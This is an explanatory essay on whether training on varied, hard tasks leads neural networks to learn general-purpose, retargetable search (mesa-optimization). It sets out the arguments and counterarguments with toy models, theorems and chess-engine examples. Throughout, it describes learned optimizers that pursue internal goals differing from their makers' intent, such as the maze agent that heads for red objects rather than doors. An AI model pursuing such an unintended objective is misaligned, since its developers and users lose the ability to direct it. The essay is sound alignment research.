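# Does training on varied, hard tasks produce general-purpose search inside neural networks?

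## What it means for training to favour a reusable search procedure

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Programmers choose how to score the network's outputs, and a training optimizer, usually gradient descent, repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the score. The trained network does well on its training tasks by some procedure that nobody wrote. It may rely on many specialised rules, or it may work out each response by comparing possibilities. People who study the risks of advanced AI care about the difference because a system that compares possibilities may be able to pursue a goal in situations that its training never covered, and that goal may not be the one its makers intended.

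Training can optimize a network without producing one that runs an optimization process itself. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the distinction with a bottle cap. A designer compared possible shapes and chose one that holds water in, but the cap doesn't optimize anything. The paper uses this example to separate what a system "is optimized to do" from what it "optimizes for", if anything. On the paper's account, whether a system optimizes depends on the algorithm it runs, not on how its behaviour looks from outside. An ordinary image classifier is like the bottle cap, because training tuned it to make few errors but it runs no optimization when it labels a photograph.

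Critics say that arguments about AI risk often blur this distinction. In *Dreams of AI alignment*, the alignment researcher Alex Turner objects that "objective" can mean either the score used in training or something inside the system that governs its choices. A reader who confuses the two meanings concludes, without any argument, that the network pursues its training score. Turner's earlier essay *Reward is not the optimization target* concerns reinforcement learning, in which a numerical reward follows good behaviour. He argues that reward shapes the computations inside the network, but that this does not by itself make the trained network value reward. In *Dreams of AI alignment* he even says that the argument for expecting accidents from AI rests in large part on "subtle word games". Some readers replied under the essay that the better arguments still hold when restated in neutral words,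 and at least one does, because it is consistent with everything said about the bottle cap.

A training optimizer need not produce another optimizer, but the argument is that it tends to when the training tasks are too varied and hard for stored responses to cover. A network could do well on such tasks with an enormous number of specialised rules, or with one procedure that takes in a situation and a goal, searches for a way to reach that goal, and can be reused on the next task with a different goal. The single procedure is simpler than the many rules, and training favours simpler solutions. Hubinger and colleagues call the resulting network a mesa-optimizer, meaning a trained network that itself searches for outputs that score well on an objective it represents internally.

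Recent restatements differ in strength. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) says only that a model facing a wide variety of inputs can gain by searching for a good answer instead of memorising one for each situation. *Institutional AI* (2026) says that compression, varied environments and complex tasks together make mesa-optimization likely in capable systems, and that encoding the behaviour directly would take exponentially more parameters. Most of the disagreement is about whether training will find search, even when search would be useful to the network. The 2019 paper called the conditions under which training finds mesa-optimizers "very poorly understood".

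### Search, targets and rules of thumb

Route-finding gives a clean example of the procedure in question. A* (pronounced "A star") is a standard algorithm for finding the shortest route across a map of places joined by roads. It keeps a list of the places it has reached, and for each place $n$ it computes

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

where $g(n)$ is the length of the best route found so far from the start to $n$, and $h(n)$ is an estimate of the distance still to go, for instance the straight line from $n$ to the destination. At each step the program takes the place with the lowest $f$, follows the roads out of it, adds the places they lead to, and carries on until the destination itself has the lowest $f$. Since no road is shorter than the straight line, the route it returns is the shortest there is.

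A* is a search, meaning a computation that considers candidate answers or plans, judges them against a criterion and returns a good one. The criterion or end state that a search is looking for is its target, here the destination. A* is also retargetable: it can pursue a different target when only the target changes and the rest of the procedure stays as it was. Ask for Los Angeles to Seattle, then for Los Angeles to Denver, and no line of the code changes. A memorised list of turnings from Los Angeles to Seattle has no such property. Nor does "keep heading north", which gets a driver much of the way to Seattle and is no help with Denver. That rule is a heuristic, a rule that gives a good answer in some range of situations without comparing alternatives. (Programmers also call the estimate $h(n)$ a heuristic. The estimate guides a search, while "keep heading north" does without one.)

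A system can handle new targets without searching. A printed table of the best routes between every ordered pair of 1,000 cities works for any start and destination, just as A* does. But a driver only looks up one of its 999,000 entries, without comparing routes, because whoever made the table had already done the searching. In machine learning, amortised optimisation similarly trains a network to go directly from a problem to a good answer, so that it doesn't need to search when it runs. The table and A* give identical answers until a road closes. After that, A* needs only a corrected map, while an unknown number of the table's entries are wrong.

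General-purpose search is retargetable search that works across a broad class of problems, including subproblems it sets itself. The part about subproblems comes from John Wentworth's *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (johnswentworth, 2022). For example, a route from Los Angeles to Seattle might pass through Sacramento. A procedure that accepts any start and end can find the Los Angeles to Sacramento leg by calling itself with those two cities as inputs. So retargeting can be useful even to a system whose final target never changes.

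Wentworth defines general-purpose search by its inputs and outputs. It takes in a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. The definition doesn't specify a method, because Wentworth also wanted to correct the picture of search as "babble and prune", in which a system generates whole plans and throws out the bad ones. A person planning a trip to the grocery store does little of that. Her calendar is tight and shops are everywhere, so she fixes the time first and then picks whichever shop is near where she will be. When she notices that frozen food means going straight home, she moves the trip to the end of the day. She works through constraints and subproblems and hardly looks at a complete plan.

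Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by its internal structure. It must search through possible outputs, policies or plans for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". A program that can search only for routes to Seattle fits this structural definition but not Wentworth's. The table of routes fails the structural definition but fits Wentworth's wording, at least for problems of that one kind. Oliver Sourbut raised a similar case in a comment on Wentworth's post. The standard formula for fitting a line to data inverts a matrix and returns the best fit to any data set without comparing candidates. He would call that a powerful heuristic and reserve the word "search" for procedures that evaluate proposals.

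What counts as evidence depends on how search is defined. An experimenter can test for search in the behavioural sense by giving a system unfamiliar problems, but testing for it in the structural sense requires examining the network's internal computations. Good results on unfamiliar problems do not show whether the network compared candidate solutions or applied rules that happened to work on those problems too.

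### Which processes count as search

There is also a long-standing objection that search is too narrow a thing to look for. *Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) divides optimization into two clusters. A selection process constructs a candidate, gets feedback on its quality, and tries again, and only the final output matters. Demski's example is simulated annealing, an algorithm that repeatedly alters a candidate solution and tends to keep the changes that help. A control process gets only one attempt and corrects its course along the way. A heat-seeking missile flies a single path, adjusting its fins in response to its sensors. A thermostat switches the heating on or off depending on whether the room is below or above a set temperature, and never compares alternative plans.

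Demski arranged some cases by how much they resemble agents. The bottle cap is at the bottom, with no sensors and no moving parts. The thermostat is above it, followed by the plant, which is like a very complicated thermostat. The plant achieves complicated things in a complicated environment, although no part of it seems to contain an explicit target. A guided missile may use a simple model of the world to track what it is chasing, but still compute its steering from a formula. A chess program is a controller because it must play a single game well, but it also has a selection process inside, because it chooses each move by examining many possible ones. Only the chess program clearly meets the definition of an optimizer in *Risks from Learned Optimization*. Demski thought that things become "agent-like" somewhere lower on the scale.

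This objection implies that a network that reliably steers events toward some outcome need not contain a search, since elaborate feedback might be enough. So a researcher who finds no search inside a network has not ruled out that it steers toward some outcome.

The line between selection and control is also blurry. An efficient search has to decide which candidate to examine next, because each examination takes computing time, so the search itself involves a kind of control. Demski tried several ways of making the distinction exact and found problems with each. Perfect feedback does not define selection, because a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller, and gradient descent is a form of selection that uses noisy feedback. Defining selection as a process that runs offline, before results matter, also fails because natural selection happens live. He ended up "somewhat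 confused" and open to the idea that selection and control are ways of analysing a system more than they are types of system.

*Searching for Search*, a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, found the same lack of agreement about what counts as search. Nearly everyone includes A* and Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs use to explore sampled continuations of a game. People disagree about natural selection and gradient descent, although both try variants and keep what works. Defining search as any process that narrows many possibilities down to a few would be too loose to be useful, because it would include an image classifier, which goes layer by layer from a noisy picture to a single label. A reasonable definition would require comparing candidates against a criterion, but would allow the candidates to be partial plans, constraints or subproblems as well as complete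 answers.

### The five steps

With the terms in place, the argument for learned general-purpose search comes apart into five premises. It needs all of them.

1. *The tasks are too varied and too hard for stored responses.* Tic-tac-toe fails this test, since a few simple rules play it perfectly. Barnett and Gillen (2024), in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*, call a task hard when very few of the possible sequences of actions succeed, when people can specify it only by its outcome, and when it keeps throwing up new and dissimilar obstacles. They have curing cancer in mind, and they accept that relatively simple programming falls outside the definition.

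2. *Search is a cheaper solution than any set of rules that would do as well.* "Cheaper" needs a unit. One candidate is description length, the number of bits needed to write a solution down in a given language. By that measure A* easily beats the table of 999,000 routes. Measured by running time the table wins, because looking up a route takes one step. (The 2019 paper also has a toy model, which counts the optimization effort spent in training against the effort spent when the network runs.)

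3. *Training prefers what is cheap in that sense.* Many different settings of the weights can fit the same training data. Whatever makes a training method prefer one solution over others that fit equally well is its inductive bias. Hubinger and colleagues conjectured that a bias toward short descriptions favours mesa-optimizers and a bias toward fast computation works against them. This premise therefore has to concern the same kind of cheapness as the second one, and a general remark that networks like simplicity will not do.

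4. *Gradient descent can reach such a search, and the network can run it.* Gradient descent moves by small improvements, and half of a search algorithm may be worth nothing. Running the search is a separate difficulty. A forward pass is one run of a network from input to output, with a fixed number of layers, so it has room for only so many steps in sequence. A language model can get round the limit by generating text and reading it back, and search carried out in that text is written-out search. Evidence of written-out search is not evidence of search within a forward pass.

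5. *The search takes its target as a separable input.* In A* the destination is a value that anyone can change. A learned search might have its target spread through the whole computation, with no "goal slot" to find. *Searching for Search* concedes that nobody yet knows what form a target would take inside a learned search, or how it would connect to the rest.

Some pessimists avoid having to predict what training prefers by assuming that the system succeeds. Barnett and Gillen say outright that their case does not depend on inductive bias. They assume that developers will build an AI able to do hard tasks, and argue that such a system cannot have memorised a strategy for every obstacle and so must be able to work strategies out as it goes. *The Problem* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett and Gillen wrote their paper, argues similarly that solving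 problems over a long time horizon is "essentially the same thing" as goal-oriented behaviour. These arguments support a conclusion only about behaviour. MIRI requires only that the AI keep changing the world in ways that bring about a particular long-term outcome, and a sufficiently good controller, in Demski's sense, would qualify without having a separable target anywhere inside it.

None of the five premises concerns what the target is. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door happens to be red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In mazes with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent may go to the doors or, just as competently, to the red objects. A search would explain its competence in either case, but the training rewards could not determine which target it had. Concluding that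 the target would be harmful takes further argument, which MIRI gives separately under the heading that such systems are very likely to pursue the wrong goals. Even the link between search and having a coherent target at all is an assumption. Hubinger and colleagues adopt it as reasonable in their 2019 paper, but admit in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for coherent objectives.

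## Arguments that search beats stored policies on varied tasks

Training a network to search takes effort that could instead go into improving its stored responses. Hubinger and colleagues compare the two uses by measuring effort in bits. A policy is a rule that fixes what a system does in each situation, and each bit halves the set of possible policies, so ten bits narrow 1,024 policies to one. They hypothesise that a given level of performance takes some minimum number of bits. Training can supply those bits in advance by tuning the network's responses, or the network can supply them when it runs by searching among possible actions.

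### Dividing the training effort

Suppose an environment contains $N$ kinds of task, and each needs a completely different policy. Training has $P$ bits to spend. It costs $f(x)$ of them to build a search that contributes $x$ bits whenever it runs, and the remaining $P - f(x)$ go into tuning. Tuning for one kind of task does nothing for the others, so each kind gets only an $N$th of it. The search works on whatever task is at hand, so every task gets all $x$ bits. If training makes the total for each task as large as possible, it settles on the $x$ that maximises

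$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

The paper leaves its model abstract. As an example, let $P$ be 10,000 and let $f(x) = x^2$, so that a search twice as strong takes four times as many bits. One more bit of search then takes about $2x$ bits away from tuning, or $2x/N$ for each kind of task. Adding search is worthwhile until the loss for each kind of task reaches one bit, at $x = N/2$.

| Kinds of task ($N$) | Bits from search ($x$) | Bits from tuning, per task | Total per task | Share from search |
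|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 997.5 | 1,002.5 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 50 | 75 | 125 | 40% |
| 200 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100% |

With ten kinds of task, tuning is so effective that search hardly matters. With 200, the whole budget goes into search, and each task gets 100 bits instead of the 50 it would get from tuning alone.

The result depends heavily on what counts as a different kind of task. If the 200 tasks fall into ten families, and one policy serves every task in a family, then $N$ is effectively 10 again and search again supplies about 0.5% of the total. According to a footnote in the paper, $N$ is vague because an environment can have fixed broad features and random details, and one could count instances at either level. A million multiplication exercises could count as a million tasks, but the method that schools teach handles all of them without comparing candidate answers. Showing that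 $N$ is large therefore requires knowing how many of the tasks need policies with nothing in common, since tasks that look different may share a policy.

The result also depends on the form of $f(x)$. With $f(x) = x^2$, training can build a little search using very few bits. But perhaps a search does nothing until most of its machinery is in place. If that machinery takes 2,500 bits before the first benefit appears, so that $f(x) = 2{,}500 + x^2$, search gives no net benefit until $N$ exceeds 100. Hubinger and colleagues also assume that the number of bits needed to build a search doesn't depend on the number of tasks, which they admit is only roughly true, and they note that the network's computing power limits $x$.

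Under these assumptions, the model supports the second premise of the argument for learned search, that search takes less training effort than stored policies. It assumes the first premise, since it starts from $N$ tasks that share nothing. It doesn't address the fourth, because it assumes that training goes straight to the best value of $x$ and leaves out whether gradient descent could get there by small improvements.

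In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues thought that heuristics had the advantage over search in many networks, because developers spent far more computation on training them than on running them. They saw chess, Go and shogi as exceptions. The best programs for those games relied on a hand-written tree search, and they suggested that a network trained to play chess well without one would plausibly have to learn something similar.

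Search also has an advantage on tasks that training never included, because it can work on a new task at once, while the training optimizer can only correct the network's policy afterwards. Thane Ruthenis, in a comment on Wentworth's post, argued that novelty therefore puts direct pressure on a system to be general. If the system keeps meeting situations for which it could not have memorised even a roughly correct response, and failure is fatal, then only general methods survive, whether or not training prefers simple solutions. Wentworth agreed that his post had missed this. The argument doesn't need the third premise, but the pressure it describes favours any method that generalises, including methods that aren't search, such as school multiplication, which works on numbers that nobody has multiplied before.

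### Storing a method instead of its answers

The compression argument is that when good performance takes a complicated policy, a network can need less space to store a way of working out the policy than to store the policy itself. Hubinger and colleagues describe a mesa-optimizer as a highly compressed version of the policy it carries out. Chess has far too many positions to list, but a tree search guided by heuristics plays well from all of them. The search can be described briefly because the positions share structure. A network trained to label random noise can't save space this way, because no method of producing the labels is shorter than the labels themselves. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that, with enough pressure for short descriptions, even training on a single long maze might produce a solver for all mazes.

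Wentworth argues that training would favour the compact version. If a policy needs only some of a network's parameters, the others can vary without affecting it. More settings of the weights then produce that policy, so training is more likely to find one of them. The compression argument depends on training favouring compactness in this way, but whether it does is disputed.

There is mathematical support for the claim about size. Dong, Luo and Ma (2019), in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, constructed a tiny world whose rules are simple and whose best policy, as a graph, is extremely complicated. The state of this world is a number $s$ between 0 and 1, and there are two actions:

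$$\text{action 0: } s \to 2s \bmod 1 \qquad\qquad \text{action 1: } s \to 2s + 2^{-H} \bmod 1$$

"Mod 1" means dropping the whole-number part, and $H$ is roughly how many steps ahead rewards still matter. The agent earns a point whenever $s$ is at least one half, minus a small penalty whenever it takes action 1. In binary, doubling a number shifts its digits one place to the left, and $s$ is at least one half exactly when its first digit after the point is 1. Action 1 can therefore set a much later digit to 1, which earns the agent a point many steps later, when that digit reaches the front.

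The graph of the rule for each action has at most three straight pieces. The best policy has $2^{H+1}$ pieces, or 2,097,152 when $H = 20$. Dong and colleagues also proved that a policy made of straight pieces needs exponentially many of them to earn even 92% of the best possible reward. A network with a fixed number of layers would have to be exponentially wide to represent such a policy. A planner that looks ahead using the three-piece rules avoids this problem because each extra step of lookahead can double the number of pieces in the resulting policy.

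But the best policy is also a one-line heuristic, "take action 1 when digit $H+1$ of $s$ is 0", which in an ordinary programming language is about as short as the rules of the world. The proof establishes a large reduction in the width of shallow networks, but no comparable reduction in description length. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that a full model of the world can also be much more complicated than a good policy, if some parts of the world are very hard to predict but don't affect the reward. For example, a warehouse robot that planned with a complete model of its surroundings would have to predict the weather outside, which its job never requires.

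*Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes the trade-off between size and time clearer. It uses worlds built from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of conditions with three parts each. A very simple kind of circuit can represent how these worlds change, but representing the best policy is NP-complete, which means nobody knows how to do it quickly in general. A network that searched could store the small model instead of the enormous policy, but search doesn't remove the difficulty. The network would need more running time for every answer, and a forward pass allows little.

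Both results support the second premise when the comparison is by size, at least in certain kinds of worlds. Dong and colleagues found similar gaps in a fair number of randomly generated worlds, so their example isn't a rare exception. They also improved existing systems on simulated robot-control tasks by adding a planner at run time. However, they wrote that planner themselves, so its success isn't evidence that gradient descent would have found one.

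### Subproblems as a reason for changeable targets

The arguments so far don't explain why a learned search should accept different targets. A network that only plays chess could have "win the game" built into every part of its search. Wentworth answers that hard problems break into smaller ones with their own targets. In a comment on the post, Leon Lang gave the example of a chess player who decides to capture the queen and then looks for moves that achieve that, although the capture matters only as a means of winning.

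Breaking a problem into smaller ones can save a lot of work. A plan with ten decisions and ten options for each has ten billion possible versions. If the decisions hardly affect one another, a planner can settle them one at a time and examine only 100 options. Lang observed that even a search for an open shop has to go through a list of shops. Wentworth replied that trying options one after another is fine for a small subproblem, but that most of the work in a good search is reducing the large problem to small ones.

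A system that reuses one search procedure, giving it each new subproblem as an input, would be more compact than a system with a separate built-in search for each type of subproblem. This is the only conceptual argument that directly supports the fifth premise, that the search takes its target as a separable input.

It supports that premise more clearly for the subproblems, though, than for the final target. In an ordinary computer program, a route-finding routine may accept any destination, even if the line that first calls it always passes in Seattle. A learned system might likewise have a flexible routine for solving subproblems, while its final target is spread through the parts that choose the subproblems. Changing the final target would then mean rewriting those parts.

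Calling a routine repeatedly also requires a network that can reuse it. Ivan Vendrov, another commenter on the post, agreed that recursion favours search, but only in recurrent networks, which apply the same weights at every step. Transformers, the design behind most language models, usually have different weights in each layer. A routine learned in the fifth layer isn't available in the tenth unless the network learns it again there, so much of the saving from reuse disappears within a forward pass. Search written out as text does reuse the same weights, because the network runs again for every word or word fragment it generates.

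Hubinger and colleagues suggest another way for a network to acquire reusable search. People often choose actions by considering what would achieve their aims, so a network that predicts their behaviour may need to reason similarly. It could then apply that reasoning to its own outputs. This could matter for any system trained on human-produced data, even when the task doesn't look like planning. However, a network may predict much of what people do from simpler regularities.

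### Heuristics that serve many goals

Searching a large space requires heuristics to guide the search, which seems to reintroduce specialised rules. Straight-line distance, for example, helps with finding a route on a road map but not with moderating an online debate. If every new goal needed its own heuristics, a general search would have to store as many rules as the collection it was supposed to replace.

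Wentworth has two replies. The first is that there are general methods for producing heuristics, and that the best understood is to relax the problem. The solver drops most of the constraints, solves the easy problem that remains, and uses the answer to guide work on the full one. In a maze, the constraints are the walls. Without them, the shortest path to the exit is a straight line, and its length is a usable estimate of the distance still to go. Someone exploring the maze can then try the passages with the lowest estimates first.

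The distance estimate in A* can also come from solving a relaxed problem, one with some constraints removed. Every route allowed in the original problem is still allowed in the relaxed one, so an exact solution to the relaxed problem never overestimates the remaining distance. A* needs this property to guarantee that it finds a shortest route. Wentworth's busy shopper also relaxes her problem when she chooses a time to shop before considering anything else.

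Wentworth also replies that heuristics tend to depend much more on the environment than on the goal. Finding a free hour first is a good way for someone with a full calendar to plan a meeting, a workout or a holiday, but a poor way for someone with plenty of time to plan any of them. He attributes this to stable constraints in the environment, such as the speed of travel or a shortage of money, a few of which limit most projects. Reusing a heuristic across goals saves storage. On a road map, for example, the positions of 1,000 cities are enough to calculate a straight-line estimate for each of the 999,000 ordered pairs, so storage grows with the number of cities rather than the number of possible journeys.

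These replies weaken an objection to the second premise by showing how a search could be both general and reasonably efficient. They also support the fifth premise, because if the heuristics hold for many goals, someone could change the target and leave most of the search process unchanged. Vendrov, who had earlier argued in a post that gradient descent does not select for inner search, called methods like relaxation a strong argument for the opposite view. He said Wentworth's post had moved him substantially toward expecting algorithms like A* inside networks, although he still rejected the argument from compression.

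The claim that heuristics carry over between goals is safest when the goals are alike. Straight-line distance helps find a short route to almost any destination, but it is little help in finding the most scenic one. The road-map example can't establish how far a network's heuristics would carry over to very different goals, which has to be tested empirically.

### What an agent's choices reveal about its world

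A system that compares plans by their consequences must be able to predict those consequences. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that the policy of an agent competent at enough different goals must contain the information needed for such predictions.

Their conditions are strict. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. Each action leads from one state to another with fixed probabilities, and every state is reachable from every other. A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent receives a goal and the history so far, and returns an action. It may make mistakes, but on every goal of up to $n$ subgoals its chance of success must be at least $1 - \delta$ times the best achievable chance. An observer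 who can give the agent goals and see its choices can then estimate the probability $p$ that a given action leads from one particular state to another. The error is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a transition that happens half the time and an agent with $\delta = 0.1$, the bound is about 0.075 when $n$ is 101 and 0.024 when $n$ is 1,001. Long goals can compensate for low competence, so an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals of up to 1,001 subgoals still reveals the probability to within about 0.07.

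The observer gets this information by offering the agent bets. Suppose a door opens on some unknown fraction of pushes. The agent must push it 100 times, and its first move commits it to one of two goals, having the door open at most $r$ times or more than $r$ times. If the door opens on 30% of pushes, the better choice is "more than $r$" for every $r$ up to 29, and "at most $r$" from 30 onward. The observer raises $r$ one step at a time and infers from where the agent switches that the door opens on about 30% of pushes. An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, which increases the error.

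The proof needs goals with more than one step. An agent that cares only about the next state has to know which action is best, but Richens and colleagues proved that its choices put no useful bounds on the transition probabilities. They also tested agents that violated the theorem's conditions. In a random environment with 20 states and five actions, every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing. The model they extracted was still accurate on average, and its error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

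Two later papers loosen the conditions of the original result. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires good performance only on average, and shows that an agent that can't see the whole state must remember the parts of its history that call for different confident predictions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random and to environments with hidden states. It also shows that the result holds for agents that don't randomise even if their goals have just two alternatives.

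An agent can predict what its actions would lead to without searching, because prediction is only one part of comparing plans. Richens and colleagues state that their theorem shows that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. Similarly, a patient reader could reconstruct much of the road network from the printed table of routes, but using the table takes no search. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that "world model" is ambiguous enough that people can see one implicitly in any policy.

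Cifuentes's proof shows that the bets themselves may require little planning. In his version with hidden states, an optimal agent works out which of the two outcomes is more likely, makes its first move accordingly, and then wanders at random until it has made all the attempts. Wandering is good enough because the goals have no deadline. The agent needs accurate probabilities and some arithmetic, but it doesn't need to find good routes.

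Even a plain list of actions contains information about the world. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) prove that if an observer initially knows nothing about an environment, learning the best policy for a single reward gives the observer exactly $n \log_2 m$ bits about it, where $n$ is now the number of states and $m$ the number of actions. For 20 states and five actions that is about 46 bits, the same amount needed to write down one of five actions for each state. Fully describing the same environment takes 1,900 independent probabilities, so competence at one goal reveals only a little about them. Richens and colleagues' theorem concerns competence at many goals, which is enough to determine all the probabilities approximately.

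Varied goals therefore force an agent to learn more about its world, although Nayebi points out that no theorem can guarantee that it will distinguish states that its goals never test. This bears indirectly on the second premise, because a network that must acquire predictive information anyway already has part of what a search requires, which means a lower $f(x)$ in the toy model. However, the network may not be able to use the information for planning in the form it takes, since the observer needed a specially designed series of bets to extract it. The theorem doesn't support the fifth premise, because it defines an agent as something that takes its goal as an input, and so assumes that the agent can pursue different goals.

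## Arguments that specialised heuristics beat general search

The main argument for search is that one procedure takes less space to store than many rules. Critics respond that search takes time to run, and that a system whose goal can change has to store knowledge its present goal never uses. They expect training to produce many shortcuts suited to the goals it rewards, with at most a little search.

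### Working out an answer or having learned it

In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Beren Millidge (2022) classifies optimisers by when they do their computation. A direct optimiser computes the best response to each problem as it arises. Monte Carlo tree search, for example, runs a new search for each move. An amortised optimiser does most of its computation beforehand, by training on a collection of problems with good answers. Collecting the examples and training on them takes a lot of work, but each later answer takes little computation.

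In simplified notation, let $x$ be a problem, $a$ an answer and $S(a, x)$ the score of that answer. For every new $x$, a direct optimizer computes

$$a^*(x) = \arg\max_a S(a, x)$$

Amortised optimization instead chooses the network's weights $\phi$ once, from examples $(x_i, a_i)$:

$$\phi^* = \arg\min_\phi \sum_i L\big(f_\phi(x_i), a_i\big)$$

Here $L$ measures how far the network's answer $f_\phi(x_i)$ is from the good one. After training, the network answers any problem with one pass through $f$, without using $S$. A direct optimizer can be retargeted by changing $S$, but the amortised network has to be retrained for a new target unless $x$ includes the target, as a pair of cities does in the printed table of routes.

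With enough computation, a direct optimizer finds the best answer there is, while an amortised optimizer only approaches the best possible model of its examples. Millidge gives the example of asking a language model for a textbook from 2100 that solves AI alignment. The training text contains no such book, so a better model of that text gives a better imitation of people today guessing at the book's contents. This limit applies to pure imitation, since reinforcement learning can reward answers that are better than any in the original examples. In chess, a tree search needs only the rules and a great deal of computation. An amortised player has to learn from millions of games, although networks trained on an engine's judgements now play strong chess without an explicit search.

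The computation needed for direct optimisation grows quickly, because the number of possibilities rises exponentially with the number of steps. Planners have done best in narrow, well-understood settings such as board games, and have struggled where there are very many possible actions, chance events or hidden information. Strong planners therefore usually combine direct and amortised optimisation. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo used a learned policy to suggest promising moves, and a learned estimate of who was winning to avoid following every line of play to its end. Millidge thought general AI would most likely be a hybrid too, and mostly amortised, though he was "still highly uncertain".

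A hybrid of direct and amortised optimization fits both accounts, since Wentworth's general-purpose search also depends on heuristics. The distinction between the two doesn't rule out a mesa-optimizer either. Millidge points out that for some problems the best way to produce the right answer may be to solve the problem directly, so amortised training could create a direct optimizer inside the network. He thought the main obstacle was the limited length of a forward pass, along with its lack of branching. He objects separately to a freely retargetable system because of the computation it would require.

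### The cost of a changeable goal

The orthogonality thesis, a standard idea in writing on AI risk, holds that almost any goal can be combined with almost any level of intelligence. Millidge (2023), in *Orthogonality is expensive*, distinguishes two meanings of the thesis. Orthogonality in design means that someone could build an AI to pursue any given goal. Orthogonality at runtime means that one AI could switch between arbitrary goals while operating. Millidge argues against the runtime version, which is close to the fifth premise of the argument for learned search.

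A fully separated system has a model of the world, a planner and a measure of what is good, and an engineer could replace any one of them without changing the others. To allow this, the system has to keep information that is useless for its present goal but might matter for another. It also has to forgo shortcuts that work only for the present goal, including stored answers to recurring problems.

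A heuristic for a single goal can require much less information than general search. Suppose 3,000 roads link 1,000 cities. A driver who might go anywhere needs all 3,000 on her map. A driver who only goes to Seattle needs to know just one road to take from each of the other 999 cities, and she never has to plan. But if her destination changes to Denver, her instructions still lead to Seattle, and the roads she needs to plan a new route may be among the 2,001 she left off.

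Millidge describes a trade-off curve between generality and efficiency, with full separation at one end, and thinks that powerful networks and humans both lie somewhere in between. He thinks the important unknown is the slope of the curve, or how much efficiency is lost for each gain in generality. He also calls the trade-off a consequence of the no-free-lunch theorem. But that theorem averages performance over all possible problems, including ones with no pattern, so it can't be used to work out how much efficiency is lost on tasks that share the structure of one world.

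How much space extra information wastes also depends on how many goals the system already has. The Seattle driver saves space because she never goes anywhere else. If her training sent her to every city, the full map would no longer be a waste. Similarly, Richens and colleagues prove that an agent competent at enough goals has to encode how its world works, whether or not it plans. So training on many goals, which the argument for search assumes, reduces the wasted space. It does less to reduce the pressure to take shortcuts. A driver who could go anywhere would still benefit from memorising her route to work. By the same reasoning, we should expect a network to store responses for common goals and do some planning for rare ones.

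Readers also disagreed about what *Orthogonality is expensive* implies for AI risk. In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter objected that the orthogonality thesis says only that for any goal there is a possible AI that would pursue it, and doesn't require the goal to be replaceable. Another answered that this version of the thesis is trivially true, and that people use it to argue that an AI with a silly goal could become far more intelligent and keep the goal. If goals and abilities are entangled, becoming more intelligent might mean partly giving up the goal. Still, an AI tuned from the start to a single harmful goal would not need to be able to switch goals at runtime to pursue it.

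### Retargeting a chess engine

Some researchers hope that AI would be safer if a network's search process could be separated from its target. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth (2022) proposed finding the search process inside a trained network, finding the network's own concept of something like "what the user intends", and rewiring the search to pursue that. He assumed that the network would have such a concept, and that the argument for mesa-optimizers would hold, so the network would also have a retargetable search. The plan fails if the search works well only for its original target, which gave critics a concrete case to attack.

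Commenting on the post, Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center gave the example of the chess engine Stockfish, which searches through possible moves and replies. It usually can't reach the end of the game, so it stops at some depth and applies an evaluation function, which estimates from the position who is likely to win. When few pieces remain, it can use endgame tables, which list the results of perfect play.

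Xu imagined telling Stockfish to maximise the largest number of pawns it ever has. Taken literally, this is trivial, because each side starts with eight pawns and can never gain one. A less trivial target is to have as many pawns as possible when the game ends. Stockfish could reuse the rules of chess and its look-ahead loop for this target, but not its evaluation function, which was built to predict wins. For example, it gives a high score to a pawn that is about to become a queen, although promotion would mean losing a pawn. The endgame tables record who wins but not how many pawns survive, so a programmer would have to recompute them from scratch.

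Even a chess engine's search loop is partly specialised, because it assumes that the opponent will choose whatever reply is worst for the engine. That assumption makes sense when both sides are trying to win. But if the engine is instead trying to keep its pawns, an opponent who still wants to win may have no interest in taking them. The engine would then guard against threats that the opponent has no reason to carry out.

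Xu concluded that the best optimizers for a fixed amount of computation "basically can't be generally-retargetable". He thought that finding equally good heuristics for pawns would probably take "an entirely parallel learning process", and that such heuristics might not exist. Assuming they do requires something like Paul Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption, which is roughly that a plan serving one set of values has an equally effective counterpart for another. By the same reasoning, an AI could have a good concept of human values and still be poor at predicting how its actions would affect them in the long run.

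But the retargeted engine would still work to some extent, because it could count pawns wherever it stopped looking ahead. With about 30 legal moves in each position, looking four moves ahead (two by each side) produces at most about 810,000 final positions, which a computer can check quickly. The engine would avoid losing pawns to short tactics but miss slow manoeuvres that lose a pawn twenty moves later. The example therefore supports the claim that a specialised search still works, but less well, when its target changes.

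Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter, asked whether Xu expected training to produce the best possible optimizer for a given amount of computation. Xu replied "Not literally the best", but he thought most training tasks would have heuristics that solve them much faster than a fully general method could. He also expected the speed-ups to multiply, so that general algorithms "just can't compete". His example was sorting. On average, shuffling 20 cards at random until they are in order takes about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ shuffles, while the standard algorithm quicksort needs about 71 comparisons.

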